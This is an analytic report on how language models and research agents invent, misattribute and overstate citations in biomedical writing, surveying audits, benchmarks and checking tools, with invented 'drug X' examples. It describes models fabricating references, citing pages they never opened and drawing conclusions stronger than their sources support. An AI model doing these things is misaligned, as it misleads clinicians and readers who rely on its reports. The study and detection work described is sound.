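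The test may be harder than ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was a known fabrication, so there may have been no paper that fitted the gap well. None of these tests covers a model released after May 2026. They show that a better model can reduce the problem by recalling more papers and by declining to give a reference when it can't recall one. Only two of the 26 models declined more than 3% of the time.

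### What web search changes

A search tool gives the model real references to copy, and software that rejects any reference not found by the search keeps invented ones out. This is probably why nearly all the citations from most models in *OpenBioRQ* led to real publications.

An ordinary chatbot with web search may have no such filter. The model can answer without searching, or it can search and still add references from memory. Xu and colleagues ran their 13 models with and without online search and found no consistent effect on fabrication. However, they turned on step-by-step reasoning together with search, so they could not separate the effects of the two. All their models date from September 2025 or earlier.

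Chatbots that search the web can also invent web addresses. A dead link doesn't prove that the address was invented, since real pages disappear. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) therefore describes checking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine for an old copy of the page. If the archive has none, the address was probably invented, although some real pages were never archived.

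### False references in journals

Authors can check and remove a model's false references before they submit a paper, so the rates above do not show how many reach print. Two audits from 2026 tried to measure this directly and got very different results.

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) defines a fabricated reference as one whose title matches no existing publication. The study examined about 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and held in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), software looked up each reference that had an identifier and compared the record with what the paper claimed to cite. If they differed, the software filtered out harmless discrepancies, then searched four databases for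 the title. It counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had the title, and as an ordinary reference error if the title existed but belonged to a different identifier.

The audit checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones, about one in 24,000, in 2,810 papers. The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026 (up to 18 February). Most affected papers had only one or two, but in a paper on urinary surgery 18 of 30 references were fabricated. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which matters for anyone who relies on reviews to find trials. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

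Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from four collections: PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. (A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before peer review.) They did not try to decide whether any particular reference was false. They measured how many references they could not match to a known publication, and compared that share with the share before LLMs came into wide use:

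estimated rate of false references = unmatched share now − unmatched share expected from the pre-LLM baseline

For example, if 0.50% of references had no match in 2022 and 0.77% had none in 2025, the estimate would be 0.27%. Subtracting the 2022 baseline accounts for real references that the software always fails to match, such as those with garbled titles or from obscure journals.

By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references in bioRxiv were false, as were 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections together gained 146,932 false references in 2025. The increase came mostly from many papers with a few false references each, and much less from papers with large numbers of them.

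### Why the two estimates differ

Part of the gap between 4,046 and 146,932 arises because the two counts cover different collections. The larger count includes three preprint servers and covers only recent months, when the problem was at its worst. But a large gap remains within PubMed Central. For the last quarter of 2025, the *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 0.27% is about 20 times as high.

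The *Lancet* audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, so it skipped 28.5 million of the 125.6 million references in its papers. Fabricated references often lack an identifier. In the neurocritical care study, 54% of the fabricated references had none, compared with 26% of the others. The skipped references may therefore contain a large share of the fabricated ones.

The audit also filtered strictly to avoid accusing authors wrongly. Its precision, the share of flagged references that really were fabricated, was 91%. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the researchers did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the audit caught. The count of 4,046 is best read as a minimum.

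Zhao and colleagues' method can catch false references without identifiers, but it counts the whole increase in unmatched references as fabrication. The estimate would be too high if authors began to cite more sources that the databases cover poorly, or if the databases became slower to add new papers. The researchers reduced this risk by using a language model to remove non-academic sources and by searching Google Scholar for the references that remained unmatched. The unmatched share was also fairly stable before late 2022, which supports their interpretation. The true rate in biomedical journals probably lies between the two estimates, but neither study shows where.

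Neither study shows what caused the increase. The *Lancet* audit lists careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and "paper mills" (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) as possible causes. Zhao and colleagues have stronger circumstantial evidence that AI contributed. Fields in which more abstracts look AI-written also have more false references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds for individual papers. But they didn't observe how any author produced a reference, and a careless author might use AI for the prose and copy false references from an unreliable source. LLMs are very likely a major cause, given how often they invent references in tests, but the audits can't show how much of the increase they account for.

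Peer review seems to remove few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the false references remained. This figure is less certain than it looks because the method estimates the number of false references in a large collection and cannot identify them individually. Some of those that remained may have been real papers that editors had no reason to remove.

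### How to check that a reference exists

Suppose a report cites a 2024 trial called "Drug X for high blood pressure in older adults" and gives a PubMed number. (Both the drug and the reference are invented.) A checking program first splits the reference into parts such as authors, title, journal, year and identifier. This step can go wrong if the text comes from a PDF, where a reference may run across two columns or contain misread letters.

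The program then searches for the paper in several places, because no database covers everything. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence: Crossref, which registers publishers' identifiers, then Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and finally the open web.

Next it compares the reference with the closest match. CiteVerifier, the program that Xu and colleagues built for *GhostCite*, compares titles by their Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other. A common way to convert this into a similarity score is:

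similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer title)

CiteVerifier accepts a score above 0.9, which allows for spelling mistakes but can also let a different paper through. For example, it would accept "Drug X for low blood pressure in older adults", a paper on the opposite condition, because that title is four character changes away from the 46-character title above and so scores 1 − 4/46, or 0.91.

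Comparing a reference's other details can show that a real study has been given the wrong identifier. In the 26-model test, one model gave the exact title of a real study on fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. CITECHECK sends such mismatches to a second language model to be checked again. A reader who only clicks the identifier can make the reverse mistake and accept a fabricated reference, because a working link may lead to an unrelated paper. Three of the 85 fabricated references in the neurocritical care study had a working identifier.

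Finally, a person should look at whatever the program could not match. Xu and colleagues show why. They ran CiteVerifier on 2.2 million references from computer science conferences, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them by hand:

| Result of the manual check | References | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Real publication | 1,301 | 51.4% |
| Website, blog or other non-academic source | 490 | 19.4% |
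| No trace of the publication | 603 | 23.8% |
| Real publication with seriously wrong details | 136 | 5.4% |

The program flagged one paper cited as "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". The paper exists, but its real title spells out both abbreviations and is three times as long. In another case, the assistants read the full proceedings of a 2021 conference to confirm that a paper supposedly presented there did not exist. They also checked 400 references that the program had accepted and found no false ones.

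### Why most alarms are false

The high share of false alarms follows from arithmetic. When false references are rare, even a small error rate on the real ones produces more flags than the false references do. The share of flags that are correct is

d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of references that are false, d is the share of these that the checker catches, and f is the share of real references that it wrongly flags.

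*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured d and f for a range of checkers, mostly on machine-learning references. The table applies these results to 10,000 references, of which 200 (2%) are false.

| Checker | False references caught (of 200) | Real references flagged (of 9,800) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 95 | 490 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 183 | 1,578 | 10% |
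| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 193 | 4,684 | 4% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 198 | 363 | 35% |

Kim and colleagues explain that the model with access to databases flagged so many real papers because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, and real papers are often missing from one of them. They recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from all the databases or its details contradict the record, and sending the rest to a person. They designed the program in the last row of the table alongside the test, so its result is probably a best case. At the 0.27% rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, only about 7% of the program's flags would be correct.

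GPT-5.1, checking references from memory, wrongly flagged real papers more often when they were recent. It flagged 41% of those from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which it had presumably never seen. Evidence syntheses need the latest trials, so a checker that relies on a model's memory is poorly suited to them.

A checker can be highly accurate on a test set with many errors and still raise mostly false alarms on a published review, where errors are much rarer. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents CiteTracer, which compares references field by field and has a separate category for cases it cannot settle. It correctly classified 97.5% of 1,000 biomedical references in a test set where the researchers had made the faulty ones by altering real references in controlled ways. The *CiteAudit* (2026) test set mixes errors from real papers with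 constructed ones. According to *MuninAI* (2026), it contains 6,475 real references and 2,967 false ones, so almost a third are false.

False alarms are less of a burden when a program checks a single report. If it flags five of 100 references, a person can look them up in about an hour. A journal that screens thousands of manuscripts needs a much lower error rate, and each flag is in effect an accusation against an author.

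### How a false reference spreads

False references have also appeared in official health documents. The best-known case is the US government's May 2025 "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. Zhao and colleagues cite it as an example of invented material in government policy reports, and refer to a *Science* article about officials who played down its fake citations. Official reports seldom go through a journal's checks, and other authors may trust them because of who published them.

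Once a false reference is in print, other authors can copy it from the reference list without looking for the paper. Search engines can then make it look real, as Google Scholar creates entries for cited works even if it has no copy of them. Xu and colleagues traced a reference to a supposed 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips. Several papers cite the article and Google Scholar has an entry for it, but the journal never published it, and the volume and page numbers do not fit that year's issues.

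The existence check used by Zhao and colleagues would pass a false reference that enough authors had copied, because it accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. They found that entries with citations but no traceable publication have increased steeply since 2024.

A second worry is that future models will learn false references from the papers in their training data, but there is little sign of this so far. In the 26-model test, 50 passages had each originally contained a fabricated reference. The models almost never reproduced it, and when they made up a reference, it was usually a different one.

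In a systematic review, a fabricated trial should not reach the meta-analysis, because reviewers extract the data from the full article, which doesn't exist. It can more easily enter the introduction or discussion, where authors often cite a finding without extracting data from the source. The University of Eastern Finland reports that some of the false references from the paper on urinary surgery have already appeared in systematic reviews.

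An AI-written report is more likely to rely on a nonexistent trial if it takes findings from papers that merely mention trials. Suppose a real review article claims that drug X also works in people over 80 and cites a trial that does not exist. A research agent finds the review, repeats the claim and cites the review. The link works and the review contains the quoted sentence, so checking that the new report's references exist would not reveal the problem. A reader would discover it only by looking up the reference the review gives for that sentence.

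## Real sources that do not support the statement

*OpenBioRQ* describes a test in which an AI agent, answering a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, stated that their efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 stayed at about 91% and cited a PubMed ID. The ID belongs to a real article, but that article is an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. A program that only checks whether references exist would accept this misattribution.

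The efficacy figure was roughly correct and the agent named the right trial, but it gave the wrong identifier. This error is easy to make because PubMed assigns its numbers roughly in sequence, so almost any number in the right range belongs to some paper. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (Saglain, 2026), two models assessed biomedical claims without a search tool. Of the 335 PubMed numbers they cited, 327 existed, but a language model acting as judge rated only three of those papers as relevant to the claim. When the models could write their own PubMed searches, 67% of the citations were relevant.

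### Kinds of misattribution

In most misattributions, the source is on the right topic. The examples in this table are invented and continue the case of drug X, which lowered systolic blood pressure by 13 mmHg in its trial, compared with 8 mmHg for placebo.

| Kind of error | What the source reports | What the AI-written report claims |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Pressure fell by 5 mmHg more with drug X than with placebo | Drug X lowers pressure by 13 mmHg |
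| Wrong population | Drug X worked in people aged 40 to 60 | Drug X works in people over 80 |
| Wrong outcome | Drug X lowered blood pressure | Drug X prevents heart attacks |
| Reversed direction | Headaches were less common with drug X | Headaches were more common with drug X |
| Association turned into cause | In health records, people who took drug X had fewer falls | Drug X prevents falls |
| Review cited for a trial's result | A review summarizes the trial in one sentence | The trial's result, with a link only to the review |
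| Claim stitched from two sources | One paper: drug X lowers blood pressure. Another: people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes | Drug X reduces the risk of stroke |

A reader can catch a wrong number or a reversed direction by comparing the claim with a single sentence or table row. Catching a wrong population often requires reading the methods section, because the sentence that states the result may not say who took part. Language models are prone to this error. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee of about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts. Most of the ten models tested drew broader conclusions than the original texts did, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralize as those written by people.

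A source can also answer a slightly different question. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) describe a ChatGPT answer that compared radiotherapy after surgery with surveillance (regular check-ups without further treatment). Its source was a study of two doses of radiotherapy. Everyone in such a study receives radiotherapy, so it can't show how patients do under surveillance.

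Citing a review for a trial's result is the mildest error in the table, and human authors do it too. The claim may be correct, but the reader has to find the trial through the review.

Stitched claims, which combine findings from separate sources into a conclusion none of them tested, are the hardest to catch because each half has a source that supports it. For example, one paper might show that drug X improves a measurement, and another that the measurement predicts strokes. Drug X may well reduce strokes, but neither paper tested this, and drugs sometimes improve a measurement without preventing the disease it predicts. Singha Roy and colleagues found stitched claims in reports from current research agents. One report claimed that combining three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run would keep response times down, but the sources had tested the techniques only separately.

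### Why searching by topic invites these errors

Many search components convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Texts about the same subject get similar numbers. "Drug X lowered blood pressure in older adults" and "Drug X did not lower blood pressure in older adults" share almost every word, so both will rank highly for a question about drug X, although only one supports a claim that it works. Keyword search has the same weakness. Because the search finds papers on a claim's subject, the model must still be used to assess what each paper shows.

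Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, measured how much topical search helps systems judge health claims. They used 1,752 claims that earlier researchers had labelled as supported, contradicted or unaddressed by the evidence. The "unaddressed" label matters because a model that treats every paper on the right topic as support will get these claims wrong. For each claim, software searched PubMed and selected the best-matching abstracts. Some systems judged the claim alone, some used these abstracts, and some used the dataset's reference evidence. The scores are F1 averaged over the three labels, where 1 is perfect.

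| Text the system received | Small biomedical classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.547 | 0.331 |
| Claim and abstracts from the search | 0.386 | 0.343 |
| Claim and reference evidence | 0.692 | 0.648 |

Giving the language models the right evidence roughly doubled their score. Abstracts retrieved from PubMed hardly changed it, and they made the classifiers worse. For claims with a known source paper, the search ranked that paper in its top ten only 22% of the time. The test puts PubMed at a disadvantage because more than half of the claims came from a public-health collection, for which the best evidence may be a news report or official guidance. Retrieval did help with claims drawn from research papers.

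Agents can make the problem worse by citing documents they have not opened. Singha Roy and colleagues studied two agents with web search that each wrote 65 reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which is shorter than most abstracts. A snippet about drug X might include the 13 mmHg fall but omit the placebo group, the participants' age and the length of the trial.

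### SourceCheckup

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, the best-known medical test of whether sources support claims. The researchers asked seven models 800 common medical questions and requested sources. Software split each response into statements and paired these with the response's sources, and a language model judged whether the source supported the statement. The dataset contains 58,000 pairs, about ten per response.

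Between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement.

An automatic judge can be wrong, so the researchers compared its judgments with those of doctors. In an earlier version of the work, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time, and doctors' independent assessments also supported the published results. An error rate of around 12% would matter a great deal for a single claim, but it matters less for the overall result if the judge is about as likely to be too lenient as too strict.

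That earlier version covered 1,200 questions and five models. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, four of the five invented a significant share of their web addresses. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 that searched the web before answering, did not, but up to 30% of its statements had no support.

The published figures for GPT-4o also suggest that unsupported statements cluster. If 30% of statements lacked support and these were distributed at random, 83% of five-statement responses would contain at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). The actual share of responses containing one was nearly half. Unless most responses were very short, some must have contained several unsupported statements, so a reader who finds one has good reason to check the rest of the response.

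### Working links and unsupported facts

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents with web search. A program extracted each sentence and its citation from the finished reports, downloaded the cited page and checked whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts. The researchers calibrated the fact check by reviewing 50 to 100 of the model's judgements by hand.

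The table shows seven of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
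| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All 11 models scored above 94% on working links and above 80% on relevance to the topic, but only between 39% and 77% on factual support. A reader who clicks a link and sees a page on the right subject has therefore learned little about whether the claim is correct. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

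The scoring rules probably understate support. A sentence fails if the page contradicts it, if the page doesn't mention the fact, or if the judge is uncertain. GPT-5.4's score of 48% therefore does not mean that the other 52% of its sentences were false or misrepresented the source.

The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a report reads: "High blood pressure is a leading cause of stroke. Drug X lowers it by 5 mmHg." If only the second sentence has a citation, the program checks both against the trial of drug X. The first sentence fails if the trial's article does not mention strokes, although the writer may not have meant to cite the trial for it. This rule could also distort the ranking, because it can lower the scores of models that cite once per paragraph but not those of models that cite every sentence.

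The results also may not carry over to biomedical reports, because the questions came from two general collections, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, whereas biomedical agents can search well-organized databases such as PubMed. Onweller and colleagues give the number of questions as 130, but the share of questions on which each model produced a report with valid citations is always a multiple of one-thirtieth (16.7%, 83.3%, 96.7% and so on), which fits a test with 30 questions, not 130. The researchers work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, not at a company whose models they ranked.

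### Whether more searching makes support worse

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the agents could search by capping their tool calls at seven levels from 2 to 150. A tool call is typically a search or the opening of a page.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
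| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6. The average is 42 percentage points, which the paper gives as "42%". Links kept working and pages stayed on topic at every level. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has collected more passages is more likely to mix them up.

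GPT-5.4's decline was uneven, which the averages do not show. Most of it came between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, with a drop of only about nine points between 10 and 100. The tables give no sample sizes, but three of the percentages for Opus 4.6 (at 10, 50 and 70 calls) fit samples as small as 39, 49 and 47 citations. Samples that small would give each figure a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and much of the decline after 10 calls could be chance.

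Alternatively, an agent that can search more may write a longer report, with more background sentences between citations. The rule that applies each citation to earlier sentences would then lower the score even if the agent used its sources just as carefully. Comparing reports of the same length, or counting only sentences with their own citation, would help separate the two explanations.

Other evidence is mixed. Singha Roy and colleagues found that systems citing more documents tended to overstate their evidence more. But within a single system, overstatement was almost unrelated to the number of cited documents (a correlation of 0.03) and rose only slightly with report length (0.12). The study measured overstatement, not factual support, and did not control how much each agent searched, so it doesn't refute the experiment. It does cast doubt on a general rule that more searching harms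 accuracy.

### DeepTRACE

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from public AI search products to 303 questions, of which 168 were debate questions and 135 came from experts in fields including medicine and meteorology. A deep research agent built on GPT-5 did far better than an ordinary web-search mode built on the same model.

Their method builds two grids, each with a row for every statement in the answer and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources the answer cites for each statement, and the other marks which sources actually support it, in the judgement of a language model. Eight measures come from the grids and the text. Two of them are:

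citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations

citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all statement–source pairs with support

In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. There are ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, and the answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. Another measure is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports, whether or not the answer cites those sources.

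These are the results from August 2025:

| Product | Citation accuracy | Statements with no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Citation accuracy alone can be misleading. Almost three-quarters of the citations from You.com's agent were correct, but three-quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any of its sources.

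Some of the figures may be unreliable. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text. GPT-5 deep research scored 87.5% on three measures, which may be a coincidence or a mistake. The judge's decisions on support correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62, in a check of 100 cases). About 15% of the sources were behind a paywall or otherwise unavailable, and the researchers left these out of the measures that depend on a source's text. In medicine, where many journals charge for access, that share could be larger.

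DeepTRACE also doesn't assess the quality of sources, so an answer that accurately cites a badly run trial gets full marks for accuracy. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim through the citation and the source passage to the reliability of the source.

### Results for newer models

The percentages from SourceCheckup and DeepTRACE are probably out of date, because they describe GPT-4o and products from August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several models since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the finding that support falls with more searching needs retesting before anyone applies it to late-2026 agents.

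In the newest medical comparison, Ekenci and Altan asked ChatGPT 61 patient questions about testicular cancer in December 2024, when it ran GPT-4o. They repeated the questions with GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. After each answer, they asked for references, and two urologists compared every source with the claims it was meant to support.

| | GPT-4o, 2024 (261 sources) | GPT-5.6 Luna, 2026 (228 sources) |
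|---|---|---|
| Source from a high-quality publisher or institution | 77.4% | 96.9% |
| Fully supports its claims | 80.1% | 86.4% |
| Partly supports its claims | 19.9% | 11.0% |
| Does not support its claims | 0% | 2.6% |

None of the sources in 2026 was invented. Their quality improved a great deal, but the improvement in how well they supported the statements was small and could have been due to chance (p = 0.050). The urologists knew which version they were rating, which could have influenced their ratings. ChatGPT cited a reputable source, the US Food and Drug Administration, for advice on where to find a sperm bank, but the cited page was about donor screening and the regulation of reproductive tissue.

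These results look much better than SourceCheckup's, but Ekenci and Altan counted sources, while SourceCheckup's 30% is a share of statements. If an answer makes ten statements and cites two sources, each fully supporting a different statement, all of its sources pass but eight statements have no support. The testicular cancer questions were also based on a standard patient guide, so good sources were easy to find.

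*OpenBioRQ* tested research agents on unsolved biomedical problems. The share of real citations that did not support their claim was 13% for DeepSeek-V4, 20% for Qwen3.6 and 57% for GLM-5.1, though the GLM-5.1 figure is based on only 97 citations. A second judge gave lower rates for DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 and a higher one for GLM-5.1. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support elsewhere in a paper, but a check of 149 citations against the full text gave almost the same overall rate (16.1% compared with 15.9%). No medical experts have checked these judgements.

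The benchmark also came with reference answers written by a language model. Nearly all the PubMed IDs in them were real, but about 74% of the cited papers did not support the claims they were cited for. The benchmark's developer therefore did not use those citations to grade the agents. Anyone who grades agents against such citations without checking them would reward the agents for repeating the errors.

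The best evidence on the most recent general-purpose agents comes from Singha Roy and colleagues, who measured "smoothing", in which a report draws a stronger or broader conclusion than its sources justify. One model searched the cited documents for evidence for and against each conclusion, and another rated the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, with 3 or more meaning materially misleading. On one set of research questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol were rated materially misleading, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research.

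The questions were not specifically biomedical. The judge may also have been too strict, since a human annotator agreed with it on only 62% of the conclusions it marked as misleading. The differences between systems are more informative than the exact rates.

The researchers then tested two remedies, again on questions from this set. They gave the agents the full text of their cited documents, told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence, or did both.

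| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Luna, misleading conclusions | Claude Sonnet 5, misleading conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each remedy helped somewhat on its own, and the two together cut the rate by more than half for both models. The reports did not become shorter or less informative. Their main conclusions often stayed the same but now included the limits stated in the sources. A developer could build both remedies into an agent for biomedical reports if the agent has access to the full articles, including paywalled ones.

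## Extracted numbers, bias ratings and conclusions drawn from several sources

The main conclusion of an evidence synthesis may not appear in any of the studies it cites. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three trials of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) by untrained bystanders. The trials compared continuous chest compressions with compressions interrupted by rescue breaths, and none found a significant difference in how many patients survived to leave hospital. But when Cochrane's reviewers pooled the trials, survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%).

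If a report linked the reviewers' conclusion to only one of the trials, the reader would find a result that seems to contradict it. A language model given the same three studies answered that survival did not differ, because the rates were similar in each trial. To check the reviewers' conclusion, a reader needs the numbers from every trial and the calculation that combines them.

### What a full trace contains

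A full trace covers every step between the articles and the final sentence:

| Step | What the trace should contain | A mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a value | The number, its page, and the table row or sentence it came from | The number belongs to another group or time point |
| Rating a study's risk of bias | The rating, the passage behind it and the reason | The reason does not match what the trial did |
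| Calculating | The inputs, the formula or code, and a label for each group of patients | The average includes the same patients twice |
| Putting the result into words | The pooled estimate, its confidence interval and the certainty rating | The sentence is stronger than the estimate |

Pointers to the exact source text work well for extracted numbers, as do links to the analysis code for calculations. Bias ratings and the wording of conclusions depend on judgement, and links can't guarantee that the judgement is sound.

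### How one misread value can change a conclusion

Suppose two smaller trials of drug X are added to the original one. All three are invented, and the standard deviation of the change in blood pressure is 10 mmHg in every group. To keep the arithmetic short, the example sets τ² to zero in the random-effects weight, which reduces it to 1/s², where s is each trial's standard error.

| Trial | People per group | Drug X minus placebo | s | Weight | Share of total weight |
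|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −5 mmHg | 1.41 | 0.500 | 57% |
| B | 50 | −3 mmHg | 2.00 | 0.250 | 29% |
| C | 25 | 0 mmHg | 2.83 | 0.125 | 14% |

The pooled result is the sum of each weight times its difference, divided by the sum of the weights:

(0.500 × −5 + 0.250 × −3 + 0.125 × 0) ÷ 0.875 = −3.7 mmHg

Drug X lowers systolic pressure by an estimated 3.7 mmHg. The standard error is 1/√0.875, or 1.07, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 5.8 mmHg.

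Suppose trial C's article gives the standard error of each group's mean, while the other two articles give the standard deviation. For a group of 25 people, the standard error is 10/√25, or 2. Medical articles use both measures, often after the same ± sign, so they are easy to confuse. If an AI agent records 2 as the standard deviation, trial C's s falls from 2.83 to 0.57 and its weight rises from 0.125 to 3.125. Trial C, the smallest trial, then has 81% of the total weight. The pooled reduction shrinks to 0.8 mmHg, with an interval from a reduction of 1.8 to an increase of 0.2, and the report concludes that the trials show no clear effect.

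A full random-effects calculation changes in the same way, from a reduction of 3.5 mmHg (0.9 to 6.0) to 2.5 mmHg, with an interval that includes zero. Every link still works despite the mistake, which a reader could catch by reading the column heading in trial C's table or by noticing that the trial's standard deviation is a fifth of the others'.

### EviSearch: a page for every value

People also make extraction errors. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 audit led by Chang Xu that could not reproduce the data extraction for 17% of trials in a large set of meta-analyses. It also cites a 2017 review that found reported error rates of up to 50%. Several AI systems now extract data, including otto-SR, which automates most of a review. EviSearch is designed to let a person check each value quickly.

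The system reads articles on trials in a type of advanced prostate cancer and fills in a table row for each, with 133 cells covering the trial's design, patients, results and side effects. Each value comes with a page number, a supporting quotation and a note of whether it came from text, a table or a figure. Two agents fill in the row separately. One receives the whole article, including images of the pages, while the other sees only the text of pages it finds by searching. A third agent extracts the values itself and then chooses between the other two agents' answers, which the software withholds until it has finished its own extraction.

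Next, a verifier does an independent second reading. It opens the cited page and works out its own answer for the cell before comparing it with the proposed value. The order matters because a number can be on the page but be the answer to a different question, like the 2 in trial C's table. If the two answers differ, the system keeps the proposed value but flags it and sends it to a person. It does the same when the first two agents disagree on a cell.

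Ahuja and colleagues compared the results with values that clinicians had recorded. Claude Opus 5 acted as the judge and could give partial credit.

| Method | Accuracy | Values with a page and quotation |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through the text | 89.0% | 0% |
| Agent with the whole article | 89.7% | 99.7% |
| Agent that searches the text | 92.3% | 100% |
| EviSearch | 91.7% | 100% |
| EviSearch, after a person reviews 15.6% of cells | 95.2% | 100% |

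The complete system was slightly less accurate than its own search agent, but it has the advantage that it flags cells for people to check. The review queue holds about 21 of a trial's 133 cells, and 27% of them contain an error, compared with roughly one in ten cells overall. But the queue catches only 40% of all errors. By these figures, about 14 cells per trial contain an error, and about eight of them would remain uncorrected after the review because the agents agreed and the verifier had no objection. The 95.2% also depends on the reviewer correcting every error in the queue, which nobody tested with real reviewers.

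The second reading reproduced 98.9% of the values, well above the 91.7% accuracy. Some of that gap comes from cells the system wrongly left empty, which had no value to reproduce. But the agents and the verifier all run on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, so they may also make the same mistakes. If the model tends to mistake a standard error for a standard deviation, a second reading by the same model would catch few of those errors. A verifier using a different model might catch more, but the experiment did not include one.

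The verifier also makes mistakes. In a variant that deleted any value the verifier could not reproduce, 53% of the deleted values were correct. EviSearch therefore marks doubtful values instead of deleting them.

About 18% of the numerical values do not appear on the cited page because the system calculated them or read them from a figure. If the agent wrote down its arithmetic, EviSearch highlights the inputs on the page instead. A reader would need those inputs to check the 5 mmHg difference in trial A.

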